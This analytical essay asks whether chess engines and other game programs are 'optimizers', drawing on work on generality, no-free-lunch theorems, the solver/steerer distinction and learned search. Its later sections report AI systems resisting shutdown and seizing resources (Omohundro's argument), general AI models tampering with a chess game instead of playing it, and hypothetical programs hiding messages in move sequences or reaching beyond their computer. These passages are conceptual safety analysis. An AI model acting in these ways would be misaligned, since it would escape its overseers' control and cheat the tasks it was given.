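Systems like AlphaZero and CadiaPlayer still need somebody to write the rules in code or in a formal language. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to do this. They gave it the rules in ordinary English and records of five games played with random moves, and it wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each one and detects when the game is over. A standard Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to choose moves.

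The first version of the code often had mistakes, so the researchers turned every move in the five recorded games into a test. When the code predicted the wrong result, they sent the error back to the language model and asked for a correction, until the code passed every test or they reached the limit on attempts. For card games, the model also had to write a function that guesses the hidden cards from what a player has seen. The researchers could also ask for an evaluation function. They had no correct answers to test it against, so they generated several and picked the winner of a tournament among them.

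The test covered ten games, including four invented so that the language model could not have seen them in training. One was a generalized form of chess. For the five games without hidden information, the model wrote correct code for the rules every time. The search, which ran 1,000 simulations before each move, played about as well with this code as with the real rules. In nine of the ten games, the system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when choosing moves directly.

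The exception was Hand of War, one of the invented card games. Gin rummy was also difficult because its scoring has several stages, and even after 500 calls to the language model, the code predicted fewer than 80% of the game's test moves correctly. The system still beat Gemini at gin rummy, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to Gemini's poor play. The results show that the method can adapt a search to unfamiliar rules, but not that it plays at championship strength, since the opponents were a random player, a general language model and the same kind of search with the correct rules.

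Passing the tests may not be enough either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that accuracy on random games does not guarantee that the code is good enough to play well. One reason to expect this is that random players rarely reach the positions good players aim for. In chess, for example, code that handled promotion incorrectly could pass every test if no pawn reached the last row in the sample games. A strong search would try to promote pawns, and so would rely on the faulty part of the code.

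*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to get smaller language models to write such programs. In its setup, the search interacts with the game only through a few functions, which apply a move, list the legal moves, identify whose turn it is, give the final payoffs and report what each player can see. Games with hidden information need one more function, to generate possible histories. If these functions are correct, the search can play the game without further training.

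This is close to the case imagined in the post. The planning algorithm stays the same, and only the description of the game changes. However, the algorithm is a general tree search that never contained anything specific to chess, and the language model does the work that used to require a programmer.

### Does ease of change measure the program or the programmer?

The same program can be easier to redirect for someone who knows the new game. Sjeng's piece values for suicide chess are six small numbers, and anyone could type them in place of the ordinary values in a minute. But a programmer who didn't know the game would have no reason to guess that a bishop should be worth nothing and a king 500. Many would have made the values negative, as Evert suggested, and their engine would have lost.

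Experts often find such changes by trial and error too. In the losers file, Pascutto comments next to the adjustment for a large material lead that the colours seem to be reversed, but that "it works this way and not otherwise".

Flint's test avoids this problem because, like the description-length definition, it measures only the size of a change, not the effort of finding it. This makes retargetability more nearly a property of the program. It also means that a program can be highly retargetable even if nobody knows how to retarget it.

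However, if a definition depends on how easily a program can be converted, whether the program meets it can change even when the program doesn't. In 1990, turning a chess engine into a checkers program required someone with Schaeffer's expertise. Today, a language model can write the rules of checkers in minutes and connect them to the engine's search, so the same engine is easier to convert. One could also argue that the engine has become less useful for making a checkers program, because the language model can write a new search just as quickly.

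Specifying who makes the change would keep the verdict stable, but which system is easier to redirect depends on who that is. A hobbyist with a text editor can give Fairy-Stockfish a new chess variant in an afternoon, but can't afford to train AlphaZero on one. A laboratory with thousands of processors can retrain AlphaZero for Go, which Fairy-Stockfish can't be configured to play. A definition based on ease of redirection therefore needs to specify both whose effort counts and which new games are considered.

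## How general must a general optimizer be?

The LessWrong definition requires an optimizer to help with "a very wide variety" of objective functions, but doesn't list them. Requiring help with all objective functions would avoid the need for a list, but a theorem from the 1990s shows that helping with all of them is impossible for a broad class of search methods.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that all black-box optimization algorithms have the same average performance across all possible objective functions.

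For example, suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible objective functions. The searcher isn't told which function it faces and gets an option's score only by checking it. If it checks A, then B, then C, it finds its first 1 at step one in four of the eight functions, at step two in two, and at step three in one. In the remaining function, every option scores 0.

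Every other order gives the same 4, 2 and 1. Letting the next choice depend on earlier scores doesn't help either, because each unchecked option scores 1 in exactly half of the functions that fit what the searcher has seen so far.

An order can still do better on some of the functions. Suppose that scores never fall from A to C, which leaves 000, 001, 011 and 111. It is then clearly best to start with C, but this order loses on the other four functions exactly what it gains on these:

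| Functions | Order of checking | First 1 at step one | Step two | Step three | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores never fall | C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores never fall | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other four | C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The other four | A, B, C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all functions, hill climbing, which moves to the highest-scoring neighbouring option, is no better at finding high scores than a method that always moves to the lowest-scoring one.

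The theorem assumes that methods are compared by how many options they check, not counting repeats, rather than by how long they take. It also assumes that the numbers of options and possible scores are finite. That is always true on a digital computer, but *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that, apart from a few extreme cases, there is no such theorem for functions on the real numbers.

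The method must also treat the objective as a black box, learning about it only by checking options. Wolpert and Macready therefore exclude branch and bound, which rejects whole groups of options based on a partial solution's score. Alpha-beta search also rejects moves without examining everything that follows them, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a chess engine.

The most disputed assumption of the "no free lunch" theorems is that every function counts equally. With 100 options scored 0 or 1, there are about 10^30 functions, and nearly all of them look like a list of coin flips. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) discusses the objection that such functions never arise in real problems.

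Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly which sets of equally likely functions the theorem covers. Shuffling the scores of any function in the set among the options must produce a function that is also in the set. The set 100, 010, 001 meets this condition. The four functions whose scores never fall do not, because shuffling 001 can produce 100. Only 15 of the 255 sets that one can form from the eight functions meet it, and for larger problems the proportion becomes negligible. Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that the problems people face in practice form such a set.

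Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. But he warns that merely knowing real problems have some pattern doesn't justify any particular method, because the method has to suit the pattern. In the example, someone who knew only that the scores followed some rule would have no reason to start with C instead of A.

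The theorem concerns a fixed method that has to discover the objective as it goes. The LessWrong definition lets someone who knows the new objective rebuild the system to suit it, so the theorem does not refute that definition.

### A small free lunch in games

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready later found that the theorem can fail for self-play, for example in checkers, where players practise together to train a champion. The champion then faces an opponent who may find the best reply to whatever it does.

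A tiny game shows how this can happen. The champion has two moves, X and Y, and the opponent has two replies to each. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss for the champion, so there are 16 possible games. The champion can try two combinations before choosing a move.

- If it tries both replies to X, it can play X when X wins against both and otherwise play Y. X wins against both replies in four of the games. Y does so in three of the other twelve, so this plan succeeds in seven.
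- If it tries one reply to each move and then plays a move that won, it succeeds in only six.

The first plan is better on average over all possible games, with no assumption about which games are likely. The original theorem requires that performance depend only on the scores found during the search, but here performance also depends on untried replies.

Wolpert and Macready attribute the advantage to essentially the same shortcut that alpha-beta uses, dropping a move once a single reply shows that it is worse than another. Alpha-beta therefore gives a chess engine an advantage that doesn't depend on anything particular to chess. The engine's piece values, however, help only because they suit the positions that arise in chess.

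### Choosing which tasks count

Since no method does well on everything, a claim that a system is general has to say which tasks count and how much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) builds this into its definition. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) It defines generality as

G(A; B) = the average performance of system A, given resources B, on tasks drawn from a distribution μ.

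Suppose a chess engine scores 0.99 at chess and 0 at everything else, while another system scores 0.6 at every task. If chess makes up 70% of the tasks, the engine averages 0.69 and appears more general. If chess makes up 10%, the engine averages about 0.1. The paper also gives a stricter measure, the score a system reaches on nearly all of the tasks. If "nearly all" means 90%, the engine gets 0 in both cases and the other system gets 0.6.

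Resources also matter, because a system that is good at many tasks with a day of computing may be good at very few with a second. According to the paper, a claim of generality is therefore incomplete unless it includes a resource budget.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on a subset of tasks isn't truly general, and uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality is impossible. By that standard no optimizer is general, since even people do very badly on most of the 10^30 functions. It seems more useful to keep the word "general" and say what range of tasks it covers.

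### Counting every environment, but simple ones most

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, include every task that a computer could simulate, but give simple tasks more weight. In their framework, an *agent* exchanges actions and observations with an *environment*, which also gives it rewards that never add up to more than 1. A game of chess, together with the opponent, could be one environment. The agent's universal intelligence is

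Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all the environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter can't give them all equal weight. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average. Wolpert says that attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorem with this kind of mathematics just assume a particular distribution of problems. Legg and Hutter's formula also assumes one, although they argue for their choice openly.

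"Universal Intelligence" gives a program that only plays chess, such as Deep Blue, a "very low" score. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe chess and an opponent. That environment's weight in the total score is then 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301, so even perfect play adds almost nothing. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 0.001.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action in each situation. The program takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. It would be terrible at chess, but it can learn some pattern in almost any environment. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had significantly reworked it.

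The formula measures a system as it stands, so having parts that someone could reuse does not raise its score. One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing at first, but sliding down on the next turn earns much more than resting would have. A learner that considers only the next reward will usually rest, and one that considers the next two will climb. Deep Blue looks much further ahead than two steps, but only through chess moves, so its planning algorithm does not help it on the slide. The LessWrong author argues that someone could extract that algorithm, but that possibility would not raise Deep Blue's score.

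The ranking depends heavily on the language of description, because a difference of only 50 bits in description length changes a weight by a factor of about 10^15. Deep Blue could rank high in a language with a very short command for chess. Legg and Hutter expect such differences to be small between reasonable languages, but this still requires a way to decide which languages are reasonable.

Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because there is no general way to compute description lengths. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all the environments consistent with its observations, but no computer could run it. It is also unclear whether people would score especially well. Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning programs might come close to a human score, because much of the brain is specialized for human senses.

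### Rewarding the ability to learn

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards success wherever it comes from. Chollet's measure, mentioned earlier for its treatment of built-in knowledge, rewards the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without some of its weighting terms, the credit for learning a task is

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the built-in share of the solution, and experience is what the system gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is high if the system has to go well beyond what it practiced. Chollet averages the credit over a chosen range of tasks.

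Suppose three programs end up equally good at a new board game. One uses a strategy written by an expert, one learned from a million games, and one learned from ten. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score, except for any rewards they missed while learning. Chollet's formula scores the third highest. He argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data, so skill at a task isn't by itself evidence of intelligence.

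The commenter's chess program clearly owes its skill to the rules of thumb and opening manual its programmers gave it. It also learns nothing from the games it plays, so it would get no credit for checkers however long it practised. A program such as AlphaZero is harder to classify, because its learning method acquires a skill from very little built-in knowledge but needs an enormous number of games.

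Chollet also has to choose a range of tasks, and he chooses a human one. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A few examples show how one grid turns into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects and numbers. As *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* notes, Chollet accepts that human intelligence is general only within limits.

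### Accepting any goal

Liron Shapira's post *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* proposes a standard that sounds more like a yes-or-no test. An AI is *goal-complete* if it can take any goal as input and then act effectively to achieve it.

The term "goal-complete" comes from an analogy with Turing machines, which are simple idealized computers. An ordinary Turing machine performs one computation, but a *universal* Turing machine can perform any other machine's computation, given a description of that machine. Similarly, a goal-complete AI could pursue any other AI's goal.

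Shapira expects AI to develop as electronics did. In 1976, the arcade game Breakout ran on circuits designed only for that game. Later games, and even microwave ovens and toothbrushes, used general-purpose chips programmed for each task. A chess engine is like the Breakout board because its purpose is built in. Systems that can play any game given its rules are closer to the general-purpose chip, but their goals are limited to games.

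Goal-completeness is stricter than the LessWrong definition. A person may rebuild a system to meet that definition, but a goal-complete system has to take the goal as it is and work out the rest itself.

A commenter objected that the no-free-lunch theorem makes it impossible to make the idea rigorous. Most possible goals, the commenter argued, specify the position of every atom in the universe, and a person trying hard to achieve them would do no better on average than someone acting at random. Shapira replied that one could be equally pedantic about computers. Most Turing machines that produce very long outputs print nearly random digits, and no computer on earth could run them to completion, yet people still find it useful to call computers universal.

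The commenter then described an AI that acts at random until it happens to reach the goal. It accepts any goal and would reach it eventually, though possibly after an absurdly long time. Is it goal-complete? Shapira conceded that very slow or very weak steering is a "degenerate case". The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "effectively", and effectiveness comes in degrees. A goal like getting rich can be achieved more or less well, whereas a computation, as the commenter pointed out, has a single correct output that a universal machine either produces or doesn't.

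Another commenter couldn't see what separates people from other animals on this account. Shapira, who counts humans as goal-complete and groups other animals with narrow AI, answered that people can represent any goal in a large domain, such as the physical world, and can often think of useful steps toward it. This leaves unclear how large the domain has to be. A crow can pursue food in many ways, including some it has never tried, but it can't understand a request to prove a theorem, and most people couldn't prove a difficult one either.

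Shapira answers such worries by saying that there are two distinguishable clusters, with humans in one and animals and chess programs in the other. This may well describe the systems that existed when the post was written accurately. But someone could build a system that falls between the clusters, so the gap isn't a boundary in the concept of an optimizer.

### More than one scale

The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an influential scheme by Morris and colleagues that labels systems either "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed replacing the two categories with five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A system at the highest level can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

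In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against using a single scale, however many levels it has. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. No finite system can achieve every goal in every environment, and even the simplest system that uses information can achieve some goal in some environment. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, but it varies along a huge number of dimensions.

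To score a system with a single number, someone has to divide the possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to do this. A system might score 3.56 under one scoring model and very differently under another that is equally plausible. They call AI a "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern, so its success or failure at one task is little evidence of its abilities elsewhere.

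They also warn against using people as the standard for generality. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, but people can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in midair.

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on a choice of language, although they are arguably not arbitrary, since they follow from a principle that people use throughout science. Other reasonable principles, such as weighting tasks by how often they come up or how much people care about them, would produce different rankings.

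Some comparisons of generality are still possible under this argument. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every reasonable weighting puts two systems in the same order, one can safely say which is more general. Comparison is harder in cases like Fairy-Stockfish and AlphaZero's learning method, where the order depends on which changes one wants to make.

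### Narrow even at chess

A system's ability can also be uneven within its own domain. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses *fortresses*, positions where the weaker side can't win but has a defence the stronger side can't break. In the post's example, White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. According to the post, people who have just learned the game can see that the position is a draw, but Stockfish, rated about 3700 against a human record of 2882, evaluated it as clearly winning for White.

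The rules of chess allow a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish recognized the draw only after the players had moved back and forth long enough for its search to reach this limit. A person can recognize the draw without searching that far, by noticing that nothing can ever change. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, does no better on these positions.

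A commenter explained why the developers had not made this a priority. They test each change to Stockfish by having the engine play many games against itself. Fortresses are rare in those games, and detecting them had not strengthened the engine enough to justify the extra complexity, although there had been some recent progress. The commenter thought somebody could probably fix the problem if they accepted a slightly weaker engine overall.

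Wolpert's point about matching a method to its problems applies here on a small scale. If a fortress decides one game in 1,000, an engine that misjudges every fortress loses very few points, and adding a check for fortresses that slows down every search could easily lose more. If the developers tested on a collection of fortress puzzles instead, they would build a different engine. Even whether Stockfish is good at chess therefore depends on how positions are weighted, and the weighting here favours positions from ordinary games.

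The fortress error doesn't make Stockfish any less of an optimizer by the search-based definition, which doesn't require an engine's scores to be right.

### Does optimizing require any generality?

People can set a threshold for generality, but they have to choose it for a purpose. Describing which goals or games a system can handle, how well, with what resources, and with how much human help is more informative. For example, saying that Fairy-Stockfish plays about a hundred chess variants once someone has written down the rules is more informative than calling it "narrow" or "general".

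Hardly anyone in this literature requires an optimizer to be even modestly general. Wolpert and Macready define an optimization algorithm as any rule that takes the options checked so far, with their scores, and picks a new one to check. Checking options in alphabetical order would qualify, even though it doesn't use the scores. Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Yudkowsky, who calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", all make breadth part of intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) excludes "domain-specific optimisers" from its definition of general intelligence, a phrase that would make no sense if optimizers had to be general.

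Shapira comes closest to an exception. When the first commenter objected that all optimization algorithms perform equally well on average, Shapira replied that by the commenter's definition no monkey has an "optimization algorithm" and only humans do. Taken literally, this would mean that a chess engine doesn't count as an optimizer either. But Shapira was using the commenter's terms for the sake of argument, and Shapira's own definition refers to optimizing toward "any other AI's goal", which assumes that a system with only one goal can be optimizing for it.

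## Does a narrow game program optimize anything beyond the game?

A chess engine might be optimizing only its own calculation, or also the board, or even something in the wider world. Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the search-based definition, argues in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* (2019) that people use the word for two kinds of system and often switch between them without noticing.

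The first kind of system, which we'll call a *solver*, solves a formal optimization problem. One of Skalse's examples is a linear program solver, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The second kind, a *steerer*, pushes its environment towards some state, as people do.

A system can run an optimization algorithm without steering its environment, or the reverse. If someone connected a linear program solver to the controls of a simulated robot, we would have no reason to expect its output to push the robot in any particular direction. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards runs no optimization algorithm, but it will gradually learn to steer its environment.

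A chess engine is clearly a solver, since it takes a position and calculates a high-scoring move. Someone studying an old game may look at that move without playing it. The engine becomes a steerer when a person, a website or a robot arm carries out its moves. The same calculation, repeated every turn, then pushes the board towards positions where the engine has won.

WorstFish is a Lichess program that plays the move Stockfish rates lowest. The Stockfish inside it still looks for good moves, but the program as a whole steers towards losing. A solver's objective therefore doesn't tell us which outcome the larger system will steer towards, because that also depends on how the system uses the solver's output.

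Skalse mainly criticizes an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that software with a powerful search process might produce a plan that begins with getting more computing power and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that the argument starts with a system that solves problems and ends with one that steers the world around it, without explaining the step between them. A better chess engine finds better moves, but that alone doesn't make it tend to act on its owner.

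### Is every solver also a steerer?

One commenter on Skalse's post argued that a running program does more than solve its assigned problem. An algorithm on paper affects nothing, but a running program is a physical arrangement that corresponds to the algorithm, and it works by changing the matter around it, such as the computer's memory. Engineers try to confine those changes but may fail. On this view, calling a program a mere solver leaves out its physical effects, which is harmless only as long as we remember the omission.

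Skalse had anticipated the objection with an example of two computers, one that solves very large linear programs very quickly and another that solves linear programs but also tries to stop people from turning it off. Power doesn't explain the difference between them, because the first may be the better solver.

Another commenter answered that every running program changes its surroundings somehow, but steering them means systematically bringing about a certain state. A chess engine, for example, warms the room but steers only the board. If someone moves one of its bishops, its next moves take the change into account, but it does nothing when an open window cools the room.

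This side of the argument seems stronger, though the first commenter is right that effects can reach outside the computer. The second commenter described an optimizer that searches for the program that will answer its question soonest. If it compares programs by how quickly they actually finish, the winner might be one that breaks into a bank account and buys faster hardware. If it estimates their speed with a fixed formula, buying hardware would not improve a program's score. The outcome depends on whether events outside the computer affect the scores.

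An ordinary chess engine scores moves using only its evaluation function and the rules, so nothing that happens in the room can raise a move's score. Training, however, can reward results that depend on the real machine. Hubinger remarked in the comments that a solver won't generally turn itself into a steerer, but that a training procedure can turn it into one.

A hypothetical case from another LessWrong discussion suggests how training might lead a program like AlphaZero to affect things outside the game. Tree search can use so much memory that the computer runs out, and the operating system may then shut down other programs. This frees memory for the search and improves play. Training might therefore reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game, although nothing in the network represents the other programs. The benefit might be too small for training to pick up, and a cap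 on memory would prevent the problem. An engine with fixed code couldn't acquire the habit.

### Searching over one's own actions

Hubinger prefers to keep "optimizer" for solvers. In the same comments, he defines an *agent* as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. He finds this definition more useful than Skalse's second sense because it refers to a mechanism rather than behaviour. Another commenter was puzzled that the definition makes agents a special case of solvers, since a program could meet it without doing anything of interest in the world.

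An engine playing a game easily meets the definition of an agent, because it searches over the moves it could make now and later. When it analyses a game between two people, it runs the same search, but the moves aren't its own to play. If displaying a recommended move counts as an action, the engine is still an agent, but so is a linear program solver, which displays numbers. If a move counts as an action only when somebody carries it out, whether the engine is an agent depends on something outside its mechanism, which Hubinger wanted to avoid.

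| System | Solver? | Steerer? | Agent in Hubinger's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program solver | Yes | No | Only if displaying an answer is an action |
| Chess engine analysing someone else's game | Yes | No | Only if displaying a move is an action |
| Chess engine playing a game | Yes | Yes, on the board | Yes |
| Simple learner with a table of rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Complete table of chess moves, playing a game | No | Yes, on the board | No |

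Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides the idea of an optimizer along similar lines, into selection and control, and notes that the search-based definition covers only selection. A chess engine does some of each when it plays. It is selecting while it searches, since it can try a move and take it back, but choosing a move on the board is control because the move is final.

### Does the engine try to win?

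The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) used chess to argue that even a harmless-looking goal can lead a system far beyond its task. He claimed that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers are very careful. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains that a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once somebody has turned it off. Similar reasoning applies to seeking more resources and resisting a change of goal.

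The argument in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) assumes an intelligent system, meaning one that takes whatever actions in the world are most likely to achieve its goal and has at least some ability to predict their effects. A chess engine predicts only how moves change a position. Its game tree has no branch in which somebody unplugs the computer, so the engine gives that event no score. Omohundro's reasoning may well be valid for a robot that understands its situation, but a chess engine isn't an intelligent system in this sense.

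The talk also contrasts two ways of giving a robot its goal. If the goal is to raise an internal count of games won, the robot can increase the count without playing, but this doesn't help if the goal concerns real games. An ordinary engine's objective differs from both. It scores positions in a tree, and its calculation doesn't use the number of games it has won.

More recently, the dispute has been about Stockfish. *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI, calls Stockfish's behaviour goal-oriented. It uses the term for a system that persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the system has anything like human desires. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, and if the opponent blocks its plan, it immediately switches to another.

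The LessWrong post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a chess bot doesn't pursue anything beyond the game. Once training is over, the bot gets no reward for winning. It doesn't look for more games to win, try to frustrate human opponents, or bait weak ones into mistakes. If the opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the game nor starts making illegal moves itself. According to the post, deeper networks and longer training wouldn't change any of this, because training rewards only the choice among legal moves, and any part of the network that dealt with the rest of the world would be wasted.

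Many different objectives lead to the same chess moves. For example, "win by any means" and "choose the best legal move" result in the same move in every position, as long as legal moves are the only options. The two objectives differ outside the game, where bribing the opponent would serve only the first. Training on chess games alone therefore does not favor the first objective over the second.

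Hubinger made a related point on the AXRP podcast about OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it consists mostly of heuristics that training selected because they win games, even though it looks as if it is trying to win. A classical chess engine does have an objective, so the only question is how far that objective extends.

The post overstates one detail when it says the bot doesn't know that the boards it receives belong to the same game. An engine needs the earlier positions to apply the rule that allows a draw when a position occurs three times. But the engine treats this history as one more fact about the current position, so the main argument still holds.

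### The replies

The first commenter on the post replied that MIRI isn't predicting that Stockfish will become dangerous, but fears that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is when choosing among legal moves. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* confirmed this, and had never heard anyone say that enough optimization would make a chess bot dangerous. The chess example was meant to show that machines can outdo people at a cognitive task and pursue a single end over many turns.

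Both sides therefore accept that Stockfish steers the board towards a win, but they still disagree, partly over the word "goal". The post reserves it for cases where a simple description predicts what a system will do. "Trying to win" predicts the engine's behavior within the game, but in the real world it predicts many actions that the engine never takes.

However, the description "trying to win by legal chess moves" is nearly as short and predicts the engine's behaviour correctly in both places. By the author's own standard, the engine would then have a goal, only a narrower one. The author nearly accepts this, allowing that the engine's goal may be very different from simply winning.

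The MIRI employee and the author also disagree about what makes a chess engine safe. The employee thinks it is safe because it has few possible outputs, so someone could list them all in advance and check that none is liable to kill everyone. The author thinks it is safe because its training is narrow. A language model can output almost anything, but the author expects that training one to play chess would make it good at chess without giving it any desire to win.

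A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, so an engine has at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible outputs, not counting the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. But moves that are harmless individually could still form a harmful sequence. Over 40 turns, a player's choices could encode about 205 bits, enough for a 25-character message, if it didn't have to play well. A program that understood people might find a use for such a message. A chess engine can't, because it has no representation of a reader. Checking the moves one by one would miss this difference between the two programs.

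*Agents are dangerous* argues that an agent's *world model*, its internal picture of how things work, limits what the agent can aim for, and that the agent can potentially aim for any possibility the model can express. Agents usually learn their models from observation, so one that made the right observations might begin to model itself and then consider changing its own design. A classical chess engine's model consists of the rules of chess, and playing more games doesn't add anything to it.

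### More power or more options?

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes two versions of chess. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while nobody is looking. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two players, and the rules are its laws of physics. An engine in a real tournament is still playing logical chess, so it adapts when somebody moves its bishop but would do nothing to stop them from moving it again.

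More computing power lets a chess engine look further ahead, but it still chooses from the same 35 or so moves. Extra power would not help the checkers program that cannot lose, because a perfect opponent would still hold it to a draw. A much weaker player could beat the same opponent by altering the board. Being able to act outside the game adds options, some of which lead to results that no amount of skill at the game can achieve. In 2025, researchers reported that some general-purpose AI models had tampered with a chess game instead of playing it, which is not among the options an ordinary chess engine evaluates.

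Being able to play many games doesn't give a program this kind of breadth. Fairy-Stockfish and general game-playing programs accept new rules, but they model nothing beyond the game those rules define. A program can therefore be easy to redirect, as the LessWrong definition requires, without being able to act outside its task.

To optimize anything beyond the game, a search would need a model of something beyond the game. A commenter on Skalse's post imagined describing the world in one enormous logical formula and giving it to a very powerful SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. The commenter thought the solver would look like a steerer if someone asked it for actions that would achieve a goal, though it might be no different from a solver that schedules trains. Another commenter asked whether this would still hold if the solver found the plan but didn't carry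 it out. The first commenter was inclined to say that it would then be only a solver, which puts it in the same position as a chess engine whose moves nobody plays.

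## What follows for trained networks that may plan internally?

It matters little whether we call a classical chess engine an optimizer, because we can see its search in the source code. A trained network is harder to read, and a person inspecting it has to decide in advance what to look for. The description-length definition was written with this use in mind. It was meant to be narrow, partly because a detector for learned optimizers would be little help if it also flagged toasters and leaves.

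A definition that counts only redirectable systems as optimizers can be too narrow for detecting networks that plan. Training might produce a network that plans well in one game, but whose planning mechanism depends so heavily on the rules that no small change would make it useful elsewhere. A detector based on this definition would miss it. How often this would happen depends on what kind of search networks learn.

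### General-purpose search

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects advanced networks to learn *general-purpose search*, a procedure that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to handle every possible problem.

Wentworth argues that people don't plan by producing complete candidates and throwing out the bad ones, which is how many people picture search. He also objects that this method is very inefficient when nearly all candidates are bad. Someone with a full diary who needs groceries may begin by looking for a free hour and ignoring everything else, which rules out most possible trips at once. They then consider the other constraints, such as which shop is nearby at that hour and how to get the frozen food home before it melts.

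*Relaxation* means solving an easier version of a problem with some constraints removed, and it can produce heuristics automatically. In a maze, if we ignore the walls, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line. The path-finding algorithm A* can add the length of that line to the distance already covered and explore the place with the lowest total first. A junction 3 steps from the start and 4 from the exit in a straight line has a total of 7, so A* explores it before one with distances of 2 and 9, which total 11. The walls may make the real route much longer, but the estimate is still useful, and nobody had to supply it for this particular maze.

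The procedure also works through subproblems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. Wentworth argues that a search that calls itself this way benefits from accepting different goals, so it will tend to be retargetable.

Chess fits this argument only partly. Alpha-beta also calls itself on subproblems, but only the position changes from one to the next, while the rule for who has won stays the same. A search can therefore be recursive without being able to accept a new goal. Wentworth also says that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. For example, a busy person planning either a meeting or a holiday can start by checking their diary. In chess, knowing how a knight moves is useful for any goal, but the usual piece values don't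 carry over to losing chess, as its programmers found.

### Would training favour it?

Wentworth's argument that training favours general search resembles one that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. Suppose two methods do equally well in training, but one needs half of a network's parameters and the other needs all of them. With the first method, the remaining parameters can take almost any value, so many more settings of the whole network implement it, and training is more likely to find one. If the training tasks vary widely, a single general procedure should need fewer parameters than separate methods for each task.

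One commenter rejected this argument for current machine learning. The commenter said that the standard explanation of why large networks generalize is that training favours small weights, which is different from favouring short descriptions. The commenter added that if so many parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance drops sharply after a factor of about two. Another commenter replied that having half the parameters free would already be a lot, and that the freedom might lie in combinations of parameters, so that nobody could remove it by deleting individual ones.

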